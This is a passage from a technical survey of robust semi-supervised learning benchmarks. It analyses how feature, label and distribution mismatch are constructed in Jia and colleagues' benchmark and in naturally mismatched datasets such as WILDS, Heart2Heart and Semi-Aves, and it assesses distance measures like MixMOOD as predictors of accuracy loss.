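For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Jia and colleagues again split the data in half, keep 20 labels per class from the first half, and convert the second half to grayscale. The unlabeled set at level $t$ combines $(1-t)\,n_u$ color images from the first half with $t\,n_u$ gray ones from the second. Raising $t$ therefore removes images that match the labeled data as well as adding ones that don't.

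The main text of the paper describes converting images to grayscale, but the appendix describes making them gray by dropping two of the three color channels. These operations give different pictures. Standard grayscale conversion takes a weighted average of red, green and blue:

$$0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Dropping color channels may preserve some of the color information that the test is supposed to remove. For example, suppose a pixel of orange fox fur has RGB values (230, 120, 40) and a pixel of wolf fur has values (140, 140, 140). Converting them to grayscale gives brightnesses of 144 and 140, so they look almost the same. Keeping only the red channel gives 230 and 140, so the fox is still easy to tell from the wolf.

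AG News is a collection of news stories on four topics: world, sport, business, and science and technology. Half of the stories provide 100 labeled examples and the test set. Jia and colleagues leave some stories in the other half intact and replace 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the rest with placeholders. They call this truncation in the main text, which would mean cutting off the end of each story, but mention only dropping tokens in the appendix. The difference could matter because news stories usually put the main facts first. "Central bank raises rates as inflation climbs" is still recognizable as business news from its first half, but it might not be without "bank", "rates" and "inflation".

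The number of unlabeled stories also changes with $t$. Jia and colleagues use as many as the required proportions allow, where $n_I$ is the number of intact stories and $n_O$ the number of shortened ones:

$$n_u = \min\left(\frac{n_I}{1-t}, \frac{n_O}{t}\right)$$

With 30,000 of each kind, the unlabeled set looks like this:

| $t$ | Intact | Shortened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
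| 0.2 | 30,000 | 7,500 | 37,500 |
| 0.4 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.6 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.8 | 7,500 | 30,000 | 37,500 |
| 1 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Up to $t = 0.4$, the experiment adds shortened stories and keeps all the intact ones. From 0.6 on, it mostly removes intact stories. A curve that is flat at first and then falls might therefore mean that adding shortened stories does no harm but losing intact ones does. On CIFAR, raising $t$ always replaces good images with mismatched ones.

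### Rows far from the center of their class

For distribution mismatch in tables, Jia and colleagues compute the center of each class and sort its rows by distance from that center. The nearer half supplies the labeled and test data, and the farther half supplies the unlabeled data. As $t$ increases, the unlabeled rows come from farther out. For a class with $n_c$ rows, the selected slice of the farther half runs from row

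$$0.5\,n_c\left(t - \frac{1}{s}\right) \quad \text{to row} \quad 0.5\,n_c\,t$$

where $1/s$ is the width of a slice. Iris has 50 flowers per species, so the farther half contains 25. With $s = 5$, the slice at $t = 0.2$ consists of the nearest five of these flowers, and the slice at $t = 1$ of the farthest five. This gives 15 unlabeled flowers in total, no more than the number of labeled ones, so this version of iris is a poor model of SSL.

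At $t = 0$, the formula selects the rows from −5 to 0, which don't exist. Jia and colleagues report accuracies at $t = 0$, so they must have used some rows. If these came from the farther half like the others, the labeled and unlabeled data already differ at $t = 0$, and the curve has no matched starting point. The same passage describes the selected rows as "labeled data", which must be an error for "unlabeled data".

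A deeper problem with selecting rows by distance is that it can violate the formal setting's assumption that the probability of each class, given the complete features, is the same in the labeled and unlabeled data. Suppose a table has one feature, class A is centered at 0 and class B at 10, and one unusual row of class A has the value 9.5. The labeled rows near 10 all belong to B. The unlabeled data leaves out the B rows near 10 because they are close to their own center, so its only row there is the one from A. A model that learned the right rule from the labeled data would give this row the wrong pseudo-label. Such cases should be rare when classes are far apart, but the letter dataset has 26 classes described by only 16 numbers, so some overlap is likely.

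### Other collections and other classes

Jia and colleagues construct distribution mismatch in images and text from pairs of existing collections. The collections differ naturally, but the experimenter controls how much of each goes into the unlabeled set.

Image-CLEF comes from a 2014 competition in which a model had to classify images from one collection after learning from others. The competition's page, ImageCLEF's *Domain adaptation*, lists 12 classes, such as bird, bus and bottle, with 50 images per class from each source collection, or 600 images per collection. The competition had four source collections and a separate target collection, but researchers now often use the version that Wu, Inkpen and El-Roby (2024) describe in *ImageCLEF-DA*, which has three collections, Caltech-256, ImageNet and Pascal VOC. These can form six ordered pairs, with the labeled images from one collection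 and the mismatched images from another.

Jia and colleagues label 100 images from the first collection and use half of the remaining 500 for testing. The other half is available as matching unlabeled data. With $n_s$ images in the first collection and $n_t$ in the second, the size of the unlabeled set is

$$n_u = \min(0.5\,(n_s - 100),\ n_t) = \min(250, 600) = 250$$

At $t = 0.2$, for example, the model trains on 200 unlabeled images from the first collection and 50 from the second. The published accuracies fit these numbers because each matches a multiple of 1/750 after rounding, as three runs on 250 test images would produce.

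This is a small experiment for a method that is supposed to learn from abundant unlabeled data. There are only 2.5 unlabeled images per labeled one, and each step in $t$ replaces 50 images. The test set has only 250 images, so at 90% accuracy the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. Every method also starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which is one of the three collections, so the network may already have trained on some of the unlabeled or test images with their correct labels.

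The text dataset is built the same way but has many more examples. The labeled and test data are IMDB film reviews, the mismatched data are Amazon product reviews, and the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With 50,000 IMDB reviews and at least as many from Amazon, the formula gives 24,950 unlabeled reviews for 100 labeled ones. IMDB/Amazon is therefore closer than Image-CLEF to the usual SSL setting, where unlabeled examples far outnumber labeled ones.

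For label mismatch, Jia and colleagues keep about half of the classes as known: two of three in iris and wine, 13 of 26 in letter, five of ten in CIFAR-10, 50 of 100 in CIFAR-100, and two of four in AG News. A fraction $t$ of the unlabeled examples comes from the other classes. In the instructions for tabular datasets, the terms for matching and mismatched examples are swapped. Following them literally would give only unseen classes at $t = 0$ and only known classes at $t = 1$, which would reverse the curve.

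### Checking the description against the results and the toolkit

Some errors affect the published results as well as the description. On the letter dataset, the supervised model XGBoost and six older, statistical SSL methods each have the same results under feature mismatch as under label mismatch, to three decimal places. The feature mismatch test has 26 classes and the label mismatch test has 13, so at least one set of these results is almost certainly a copying error.

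The number of runs behind the tables is also uncertain. Jia and colleagues report averaging three runs at each level, but the accuracies on wine with missing features are all multiples of 1/370 after rounding, which fits five runs on 74 test rows. Three runs would give multiples of 1/222, which can't produce some of the published values, such as 88.1%. More runs make an average more reliable, so this doesn't weaken the results, but it shows that the description doesn't always match what the researchers did.

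The experiments use *LAMDA-SSL* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an open-source toolkit from the same group. Its README doesn't specify how to remove color, which words to drop, or whether all rows lose the same features, and its examples follow the label-hiding protocol without creating a mismatch. Jia and colleagues have also released the benchmark datasets and their implementations. Anyone rebuilding the datasets from the appendix alone has to make these choices and should report them with the results.

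### Why equal levels don't mean equal mismatch

The recipes produce very different data at the same value of $t$. At $t = 1$:

- In iris with missing features, all the unlabeled rows are identical and contain no information about individual flowers.
- In CIFAR-10, the unlabeled images have lost their color but still show the shapes of the animals and vehicles.
- In AG News, every unlabeled story still has half of its tokens.
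- In Image-CLEF, the unlabeled images are complete and show the same 12 kinds of object.

If one method loses 5 points between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ on iris and another loses 5 points on Image-CLEF, they aren't necessarily equally robust. Comparing methods on the same dataset is safer because they all face the same mismatch at each value of $t$.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of mismatch. Jia and colleagues conclude that SSL is less robust to feature and label mismatch than to distribution mismatch. They base this on the difference between accuracy at $t = 0$ and mean accuracy over all levels, averaged over methods and datasets. The difference is 1.5 percentage points for distribution mismatch, 1.9 for feature mismatch and 2.0 for label mismatch. But the feature tests include tables with every value missing, and the distribution tests include nothing as extreme. The gap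 of 0.4 or 0.5 points may reflect how severe the tests were rather than a general difference between kinds of mismatch.

A partial remedy would be to report how often the supervised-only baseline misclassifies the unlabeled examples at each level of mismatch. Benchmark builders can calculate this because they have the hidden labels. Suppose the baseline gets 30% of color images and 55% of gray images wrong. In a share design at $t = 0.4$, its error on the unlabeled set is $0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 55\% = 40\%$. A researcher could then compare results at this level with those from a tabular dataset where the baseline also gets 40% of the unlabeled rows wrong. Baseline error would still be an imperfect measure, because confident mistakes harm pseudo-labeling more than doubtful ones, which the confidence threshold removes.

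### Random and systematic loss of features

In the constructed datasets, the images that lose their color and the features removed from a table are chosen at random. In real data, features are usually missing for a reason. Black-and-white photographs, for example, tend to be older than color ones or come from infrared cameras at night, so they may show different animals in different places. A clinic that doesn't record the result of an expensive scan may also treat healthier patients than a large hospital does. Real feature mismatch therefore often comes with distribution mismatch, which random removal doesn't reproduce.

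Random removal of color is useful as an experimental control. If the gray images are otherwise a random sample of the same collection, any difference in accuracy between using them and using color images must come from the missing color. The experimenter also has both versions of each image, so they can measure the feature term in the error bound directly. Real black-and-white photographs have no color originals for this comparison.

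The more serious weakness of random masking is that it treats all features as equally important. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied how missing features affect models for tabular data, using 12 datasets of 150 to 83,733 rows. They trained the models on complete labeled rows with ordinary supervised learning, not SSL. They then removed features from the test rows and filled each gap with the feature's average in the training data, or its most common value if the feature was categorical.

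Cheng and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly each one correlates with the answer. They then removed features one at a time, from the least relevant upward, from the most relevant downward, or at random. Performance fell roughly in proportion to the importance of the missing features. Losing the same number of features can therefore be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on which ones are missing. The ranking is approximate, because four measures of importance agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6.

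This result is relevant to SSL because a pseudo-label is a prediction for a row that may have missing features. TabFSBench measures how much less accurate such predictions become, but it doesn't measure the other part of the problem in SSL, which is what happens when a model then trains on its own wrong predictions.

TabFSBench also averages over far more random choices than an SSL experiment can. For each proportion of missing features, Cheng and colleagues tested up to 10,000 combinations. They could test this many because they trained each model once and changed only the test data, whereas an SSL experiment has to train a new model for every change to the unlabeled data. There are 8,008 ways to remove six of the 16 features in the letter dataset. If all rows lose the same six, an experiment with three runs covers at most three of these combinations, and its result could depend heavily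 on which ones.

An approach that needs less compute would be to reuse the feature ranking and train SSL models twice at each level, once without the most relevant features and once without the least relevant ones. The two curves would show how much the choice of features matters and would take twice the compute of a single curve. This approach would also be closer to real cases in which a particular sensor fails or a particular test is unavailable.

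### Corrupted images and changes of style

*Generalized Semi-Supervised Learning via Self-Supervised Feature Adaptation* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tests SSL using labeled images from CIFAR-100 and unlabeled data with corrupted CIFAR-100 images mixed in. A setting called the ratio controls the fraction of corrupted images, so this is a share design. Further experiments use existing collections of images of office and household objects, where the labeled images have one style and the unlabeled images have another or a mixture of several.

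Although Liang and colleagues call the problem "feature distribution mismatch", it is distribution mismatch in the terms used here, because a corrupted image still has all its pixels and color channels. Their unlabeled data follow a mixture, which in the notation used above is

$$(1-t)\,P_0 + t \sum_{k} v_k\,Q_k$$

Here each $Q_k$ is a different mismatched distribution, and the shares $v_k$ add up to 1. The gray CIFAR test has only one kind of mismatched image, so a method might do well only because it handles missing color. A mixture of ten corruptions makes it less likely that a method does well by handling just one of them.

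Liang and colleagues also changed the test data. They measured accuracy on clean images, on images with the same corruptions as the unlabeled data, and on images with five corruptions absent from the training data. Only the accuracy on clean images measures robustness in the sense of robust SSL, and in an average of the three, a gain on corrupted images could offset a loss on clean ones.

Corruptions could also make it easier to compare the share and severity designs. The standard way to create them uses five strengths for each corruption, such as slight or heavy blur. An experimenter could fix the strength and vary the fraction of corrupted images, or corrupt every image and vary the strength. Both experiments would use the same images and the same kind of damage, so if a method did well in only one of them, the reason would probably be how it selects examples.

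### Several mismatches at once

In practice, mismatches often occur together, as Guo and colleagues note. Photographs from the internet may be in black and white, come from different countries than the labeled ones, and show other animals. A single number can't describe this, so Jia and colleagues replace $t$ with a vector that has one level for each kind of mismatch. The accuracy curve then becomes a surface. With $s$ levels for each of $m$ kinds, a full grid requires

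$$s^m$$

combinations, which grows exponentially with $m$. For six levels and all three kinds of mismatch, this is 216 combinations. With three runs each, one method needs 648 training runs on one dataset. Testing the 14 deep SSL methods on CIFAR-10 would take 9,072 runs, compared with 252 for a single kind of mismatch. If the experimenter also varied share and severity separately for each kind, there would be six settings and 46,656 combinations.

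An experimenter doesn't have to test every combination in the grid. One design tests each kind of mismatch alone and then raises all three together, which takes 21 combinations: one with no mismatch, 15 with a single kind, and five with all three at the same level. A smaller design uses only the presence or absence of each mismatch, which takes eight combinations. Either design can show whether mismatches make each other worse. Suppose gray images lower a method's accuracy by 4 points and images from another source lower it by 3. If gray images from another source lower it by 12, adding the two separate losses would badly underestimate the combined loss. But a sparse design can miss the level at which accuracy starts to fall, and it may not include the worst combination.

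## Test datasets whose mismatch arises naturally

In some test datasets, the labeled and unlabeled data come from different hospitals, cameras, regions or collection methods. Good results on these datasets are better evidence that a method will work in practice than good results on datasets with an artificial mismatch, where the experimenter has to decide which features to remove or how many pictures to turn gray. The drawback is that the experimenter can't control a natural mismatch.

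Suppose one hospital labels its scans and another supplies unlabeled ones. The second hospital may have a different scanner and older patients, and some of those patients may have diseases that the labeled scans don't include. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues list such differences as separate causes of mismatch in their 2022 survey, but the second hospital's scans can have all of them at once. If accuracy falls, the experimenter can't tell which difference is responsible.

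There is also no mismatch level $t$. The second hospital provides one point on the curve, at an unknown distance from zero mismatch. To measure how much the mismatch reduces accuracy, the experimenter also needs unlabeled scans from the first hospital. They can then vary the share of scans from each hospital, as in Image-CLEF and IMDB/Amazon, but not how much the two hospitals differ.

As before, testing on data from the labeled source evaluates robust SSL, and testing on data from the unlabeled source evaluates domain adaptation. Some benchmarks also test on a third source to measure how well the model generalizes to sources it was not trained on.

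Three papers introduce benchmarks of this kind. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) adds unlabeled data to the existing WILDS collection. *Fix-A-Step* (Huang, Sidhom and colleagues, 2022) introduces Heart2Heart, a set of heart ultrasound images. *A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* (Su, Cheng and Maji, 2021) uses photographs of birds (Semi-Aves) and fungi (Semi-Fungi).

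| | Difference between labeled and unlabeled data | Kind of mismatch | Source of the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS, tumors | Different hospitals | Distribution | Labeled and unlabeled sources, separately |
| WILDS, wild animals | Different cameras | Distribution | Labeled source and a third source, separately |
| Heart2Heart | More diseased valves in the labeled set, more views of the heart in the unlabeled set | Distribution and label | Labeled source and two further sources, separately |
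| Semi-Aves, Semi-Fungi | Extra species in the unlabeled set | Label, with some difference in class frequencies | Labeled species |

None of these benchmarks has a feature missing from all the unlabeled data, so they don't test feature mismatch.

### Hospitals, cameras and regions in WILDS

Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and kept the original labeled data and test sets. For each dataset, their experiments used unlabeled data from a single kind of source. Where possible, this was the target, meaning the place or group on which WILDS mainly tests the model. The labeled totals below include validation and test examples.

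| Task | Labeled examples | Unlabeled examples used | Source of the unlabeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | 203,029 | 819,120 | 3,215 extra cameras |
| Tumors in tissue images | 455,954 | 600,030 | Target hospital |
| Land use in satellite images | 141,696 | 173,208 | Target years |
| Wealth of an area in satellite images | 19,669 | 55,275 | Target countries |
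| Wheat heads in field photographs | 6,515 | 8,997 | Target locations and dates |
| Biological activity of molecules | 437,929 | 517,048 | Target molecular structures |
| Toxic online comments | 448,000 | 1,551,515 | Extra comments |
| Star ratings of product reviews | 539,502 | 268,761 | Target reviewers |

Most methods did no better on the target than a supervised-only model, and the clear successes were on tumors and land use. But these results concern adaptation or generalization. For robust SSL, the relevant measure is accuracy on the labeled source, which Sagawa and colleagues also report. The table below gives accuracy for tumors and macro F1 for animals. Macro F1 averages, across species, a score that penalizes both missed animals and false identifications.

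| Method | Tumors, labeled hospitals | Tumors, unlabeled hospital | Animals, labeled cameras | Animals, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised-only | 90.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 32.2 |
| Pseudo Label | 91.3 | 67.7 | 47.3 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 47.5 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 92.3 | 91.4 | 47.3 | 29.0 |
| DANN | 86.9 | 68.4 | 48.5 | 31.9 |
| CORAL | 90.4 | 77.9 | 40.5 | 27.9 |

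Noisy Student finishes training one model before using its pseudo-labels to train the next. SwAV first learns features from images without class labels. DANN and CORAL are domain adaptation methods that make the features of the two sources similar.

The same model can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Pseudo Label was 0.7 points more accurate than the supervised-only model on the labeled hospitals, but 14.3 points less accurate on the hospital that supplied the unlabeled images. The model probably gave many of those images wrong pseudo-labels, and its mistakes on unfamiliar tissue stains had little effect on its predictions for familiar ones. Pseudo Label looks harmful if only the target results are reported, but a labeled hospital that only wanted to classify its own images would have lost no accuracy by using it.

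However, labels are plentiful in WILDS, so the labeled data can correct many of the errors that pseudo-labels introduce. A set of 100 labeled images might correct fewer of them. Sagawa and colleagues also chose each method's settings using validation data from outside the labeled source. A clinic that tuned the methods on its own patients' data might get better results for those patients.

The animal photographs show that mismatched data can be useful even if current methods fail to use them. When Sagawa and colleagues added the extra photographs, with their true labels, to a supervised model's training data, its score on the labeled cameras rose from 47.0 to 54.6. Among the methods that didn't have these labels, DANN gained the most, but its 1.5-point gain was smaller than the variation between its runs.

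WILDS could also support a proper robustness curve. Its tumor dataset includes 1,799,247 unlabeled images from the labeled hospitals, as well as unlabeled images from the target hospital. An experimenter could hide all but a few hundred labels, keep the number of unlabeled images fixed, and replace matching images with ones from the target hospital in steps of 20%. This would be a share design with a natural mismatch, and at $t = 0$ all the unlabeled images would come from the labeled hospitals. Four other WILDS datasets have unlabeled data from the labeled source, though the land-use dataset has only 11,948 such images.

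### Heart ultrasound in Heart2Heart

Heart2Heart is closer to the usual SSL setting because it has few labels. The task is to recognize which of four standard heart views an ultrasound image shows. The training data come from Boston. They include labeled images from 56 ultrasound examinations, some of which are used for validation, and 353,500 unlabeled images from 5,486 routine examinations. Huang and colleagues repeat each experiment on three splits of the labeled data.

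The unlabeled images differ from the labeled ones in two ways. First, the labeled images cover four views, but routine examinations often include at least nine, so some unlabeled images belong to unseen classes. Nobody knows how many, because nobody has labeled them. Second, the labeled set was designed to include many patients with a narrowed aortic valve. About half of its patients have a severe form of this disease, compared with less than 10% of the general population, and their valves look thicker in two of the four views.

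The main test set has about 2,100 images from 120 further examinations in the labeled Boston data, so it measures robust SSL. Huang and colleagues also test the same models on 7,231 images from 17 British sites and 2,000 from a French hospital. These images come from neither training source.

Huang and colleagues published the benchmark along with Fix-A-Step, which can be added to existing SSL methods and also mixes unlabeled images into the labeled ones. On the Boston test set, its balanced accuracy, which counts each view equally, averaged 95.4% over the three splits when combined with Pi-Model and 95.5% with virtual adversarial training, compared with 94.1% for OpenMatch. They report that Fix-A-Step also beat the supervised-only baseline with all three SSL methods they combined it with. But all the models scored between about 92% and 96%, so good methods are hard to tell apart on this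 test.

The French images were much harder to classify, with accuracies of 60% to 85%. On one split, the supervised-only model recognized 98.0% of the two-chamber views but only 28.8% of the four-chamber views. Huang and colleagues suspect that this split had too few labeled four-chamber views. The French images also had a different range of brightness, so the researchers adjusted them to match the Boston images. This generally improved accuracy but removed most of the advantage of adding Fix-A-Step to Pi-Model or FixMatch. Some of that advantage may therefore have come from compensating for the difference in brightness, which a simple adjustment also does.

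A good way to study a natural mismatch is to correct one difference, if possible, and leave the others. The change in accuracy then indicates how much that difference mattered. Huang and colleagues corrected the test images, but the same method works for unlabeled training images.

Heart2Heart has no matching unlabeled set, so it can't show how much the mismatch lowers accuracy. A partial solution would be to hide the labels of some of the other labeled examinations in the Boston dataset, use them as unlabeled data, and compare the resulting accuracy with that from an equal number of routine examinations.

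### Birds and fungi

The mismatch in Semi-Aves is only partly natural. Its images come from iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of wildlife, but researchers chose which species to treat as known. The labeled images show 200 bird species, and the unlabeled images show the same 200 plus 800 others. Semi-Fungi has the same structure, with images from a Danish website about fungi.

| | Semi-Aves | Semi-Fungi |
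|---|---|---|
| Known species | 200 | 200 |
| Labeled images | 5,959 | 4,141 |
| Unlabeled images of known species | 26,640 | 13,166 |
| Other species | 800 | 1,194 |
| Unlabeled images of other species | 122,208 | 64,871 |
| Test images | 8,000 | 4,000 |

*The Semi-Supervised iNaturalist-Aves Challenge at FGVC7 Workshop* (2021) splits the labeled bird images into 3,959 for training and 2,000 for validation, but Su and colleagues train on all 5,959. People photograph some species much more often than others, so the training sets are unbalanced, while the test sets have the same number of images of each known species.

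Su and colleagues could test two levels of mismatch on these datasets because they knew which unlabeled images showed species in the labeled set. They first used only those images, then added images of other species, which made up 82% of the unlabeled bird images and 83% of the unlabeled fungus images. They kept the matching images at the second level, so any loss of accuracy came from adding other species rather than from losing matching images. The results below are for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

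| Method | Birds, known species only, % | Birds, all species, % | Fungi, known species only, % | Fungi, all species, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised-only | 52.7 | 52.7 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Pseudo Label | 54.4 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| FixMatch | 57.4 | 49.7 | 56.3 | 51.2 |
| Self-training | 55.5 | 55.5 | 56.9 | 55.7 |

FixMatch was the best of these methods when the unlabeled images showed the same bird species as the labeled ones, but it fell 3 points below the baseline when they included other species. Self-training stayed above the baseline on both datasets. In this version of self-training, one model learns from the labeled images alone, and a second model learns to reproduce the first model's probabilities for the unlabeled images. If the first model gives a bird a 40% chance of being one species and a 35% chance of being another, the second model learns those probabilities, so it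 doesn't have to treat a doubtful guess as certain.

Whether the extra species help or harm depends on the method and the network's starting point as well as on the data. Without pretraining, the extra species still harmed FixMatch, lowering its accuracy on birds from 28.1% to 19.2%. But they helped MoCo, which learns features by matching altered copies of the same image before it trains on the labels. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 38.9% on birds and from 33.6% to 44.6% on fungi. When MoCo started from the ImageNet network instead, the extra species lowered its accuracy slightly on both datasets. A network without pretraining can learn a lot about feathers and beaks from any bird species, whereas a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned much of this.

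Su and colleagues chose their settings using accuracy on the bird test set and reused them for fungi, so the fungi results are the fairer test. They also had to train FixMatch with 192 images per step instead of the original 6,144. They found that small batches made it much less accurate, so it might do better with more computing power.

*The Semi-Supervised iNaturalist Challenge at the FGVC8 Workshop* (2021) introduced a larger successor, Semi-iNat, with about 330,000 images of 2,439 species of animals, plants and fungi. The dataset doesn't indicate which unlabeled images belong to known species, which is more realistic but prevents users from comparing the two levels of mismatch. Semi-Aves and Semi-Fungi remained in use, for example in *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023).

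### A measured distance instead of a mismatch level

An experimenter who can't set the mismatch may still be able to measure it. Suppose five hospitals each offer unlabeled scans. The experimenter could calculate how far each hospital's scans are from the labeled ones, train a model with each set, and plot accuracy against distance. If distance predicted accuracy, a user could choose the hospital with the most useful scans without training any models.

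Calderon-Ramirez, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2020), in *MixMOOD*, tested four such distances. They calculate each one from the features that a neural network pretrained on ImageNet extracts from an image. The two that worked best compare histograms, as follows:

1. Draw 80 random images from the labeled set and 80 from the unlabeled set.
2. Run each image through the network to get 512 features.
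3. For each feature $r$, make a histogram $p_r$ of its values in the labeled sample and a histogram $q_r$ of its values in the unlabeled sample.
4. Calculate the difference $\delta(p_r, q_r)$ for each feature and add up all 512 differences.
5. Do the same for two samples from the labeled set, to find out how much samples differ by chance.
6. Take the absolute difference between the two sums, and average it over 30 repetitions.

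The result is

$$D = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{c=1}^{30}\left|\,\sum_{r=1}^{512}\delta(p_r^{(c)}, q_r^{(c)}) - \sum_{r=1}^{512}\delta(p_r^{(c)}, p_r'^{(c)})\right|$$

where $c$ numbers the repetitions and $p_r'$ is the histogram from the second labeled sample. For the cosine distance, $\delta$ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two histograms, treated as vectors. Suppose one feature responds to orange fur. Half of the labeled photographs of foxes and wolves have a high value and half a low one, so the histogram is $(0.5, 0.5)$. All the black-and-white photographs have a low value, which gives $(0, 1)$. The cosine is $0.5 / (0.707 \times 1) = 0.707$, so this feature adds 0.293 to the sum. The other histogram measure, Jensen-Shannon, compares the histograms with a formula from information theory. The remaining two distances look for the nearest unlabeled image to each labeled one.

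Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues compared these distances with the accuracy of MixMatch on three sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (clothes). In each, five of the ten classes were known, and MixMatch had 60, 100 or 150 labeled images and 3,000 unlabeled ones. They constructed the mismatch, which mostly involved unseen classes, by replacing half or all of the unlabeled images with images from other classes or collections, or with pure noise.

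Greater distance generally went with lower accuracy. The correlation between the cosine distance and accuracy was about −0.94 on MNIST, −0.92 to −0.95 on CIFAR-10, and −0.79 to −0.83 on FashionMNIST. The nearest-image distances correlated much more weakly with accuracy on FashionMNIST, between −0.20 and −0.35.

The table shows some results with 100 labels after replacing all the unlabeled images.

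| Known classes | Unlabeled images | Cosine distance | MixMatch accuracy, % | Supervised-only, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Other five digits | 1.3 | 74.6 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | Tiny ImageNet | 15.2 | 73.2 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 42.0 | 71.9 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 86.2 | 46.1 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other five classes | 0.65 | 47.2 | 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 48.0 | 44.5 |
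| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.58 | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 8.7 | 30.6 | 44.5 |
| FashionMNIST | Other five classes | 0.77 | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Tiny ImageNet | 1.9 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Photographs of fashion products | 11.3 | 54.2 | 70.4 |

Cosine distance was sometimes a better guide to choosing unlabeled data than subject matter. Adding fashion photographs to FashionMNIST, the natural choice by subject, lowered accuracy to 16 points below the baseline. Tiny ImageNet, a varied collection of small photographs, was the better choice, as the cosine distance had indicated.

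### Why distance may not predict harm

Images of pure noise make the correlations look stronger than they are, because they have both extreme distances and very low accuracies. Practitioners could reject such images without a distance measure. Without the noise, the cosine correlation recalculated from the published values for 100 labels is −0.81 on MNIST, −0.90 on FashionMNIST and −0.05 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is based on only six points, and some of these come from the same source at shares of 50% and 100%, so it partly reflects an amount of contamination that the experimenter already knew.

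The distance also doesn't indicate whether the unlabeled data will lower accuracy. On MNIST, unlabeled images at a distance of 42.0 still raised accuracy 16 points above the baseline, while on CIFAR-10, images at a distance of only 0.58 lowered it by almost 3 points. Because no single threshold separates safe from harmful distances across tasks, the measure can at best rank unlabeled sets for the same task.

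Even this ranking can be unreliable when the distances are small. For CIFAR-10, the distance to SVHN was 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.34, and the distance to Tiny ImageNet was 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.23. The difference between them is smaller than either standard deviation. The formula also takes an absolute value, so chance differences in opposite directions can't cancel out, and even two sets from the same distribution have a distance above zero.

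Some of the published distances may also be wrong. Three of the ten distances for FashionMNIST have the same value and standard deviation under the cosine and Jensen-Shannon measures.

A more basic limitation is that the measure considers each feature separately. Suppose that in the labeled photographs the orange animals have pointed ears and the gray ones have round ears, while in the unlabeled photographs the pairing is reversed. If half the animals in each set are orange and half have pointed ears, each feature's histogram is the same in both sets, so the distance is close to zero. Also, no distance between images can detect a difference in how doctors would label them.

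The result also depends on the network that extracts the features. A network pretrained on everyday photographs may barely respond to a detail that matters in an X-ray, or respond strongly to a change in brightness that doesn't affect the diagnosis. With a general-purpose network, the user doesn't have to train an SSL model first, but the distance doesn't reflect how that model learns. In the bird experiments without pretraining, for example, the same unlabeled images helped MoCo and harmed FixMatch, although their distance from the labeled images was the same.

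### Later tests on natural mismatch

Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection*, applied a related idea to chest X-rays from different clinics. The labeled and test data came from the clinic that would use the model, so this was a test of robust SSL. The unlabeled X-rays came from patients of other nationalities and were all normal, whereas the labeled set also included patients with COVID-19. Both the appearance of the images and the class frequencies therefore differed. Under strong mismatch, MixMatch lost almost 30% of its accuracy.

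The researchers scored each unlabeled X-ray by how typical its features were of the clinic that supplied the labeled data, and discarded the least typical. They report accuracy gains of up to 32% over two existing methods for detecting foreign images. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed which images the model trained on and accuracy improved. But they scored images individually, so the result doesn't show that a single distance for the whole dataset would have predicted the loss of accuracy.

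In *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues (2022) tested a whole-dataset distance on two catalogues of galaxies from the same radio survey. The labeled catalogue has 1,256 galaxies, classified by astronomers according to the shape of their jets. Slijepcevic and colleagues first hid some of these labels to make a matching unlabeled set, then replaced that set with unlabeled galaxies from the other catalogue. The matching set provided a baseline, which Heart2Heart lacks. FixMatch performed significantly worse with the second catalogue, and the researchers suggest that different class frequencies may be the reason.

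They measured the mismatch with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features in the labeled set $l$ and the unlabeled set $u$. Its square is

$$\lVert \mu_l - \mu_u \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_l + \Sigma_u - 2(\Sigma_l \Sigma_u)^{1/2}\right)$$

Unlike the histograms in MixMOOD, the covariances capture how pairs of features vary together. The distance helped predict the model's performance, but with around 1,000 labeled galaxies it varied too much from sample to sample to replace training and testing. A likely reason is that each covariance matrix has so many distinct entries to estimate (131,328 for 512 features, for example). The measure is therefore least reliable when labels are scarce, which is when people want to use SSL.

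A distance could still help in designing experiments, even if it can't replace them. For example, an experimenter could sort the 3,215 extra cameras in WILDS by the distance between their photographs and the labeled ones, divide the cameras into five groups, and train a separate model with each group, using the same number of unlabeled images each time. This would vary the severity of the mismatch using real photographs. The species would probably change along with the lighting and background, so the experimenter should also report the class frequencies in each group where labels are available.

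## Measures computed from accuracy across levels of mismatch

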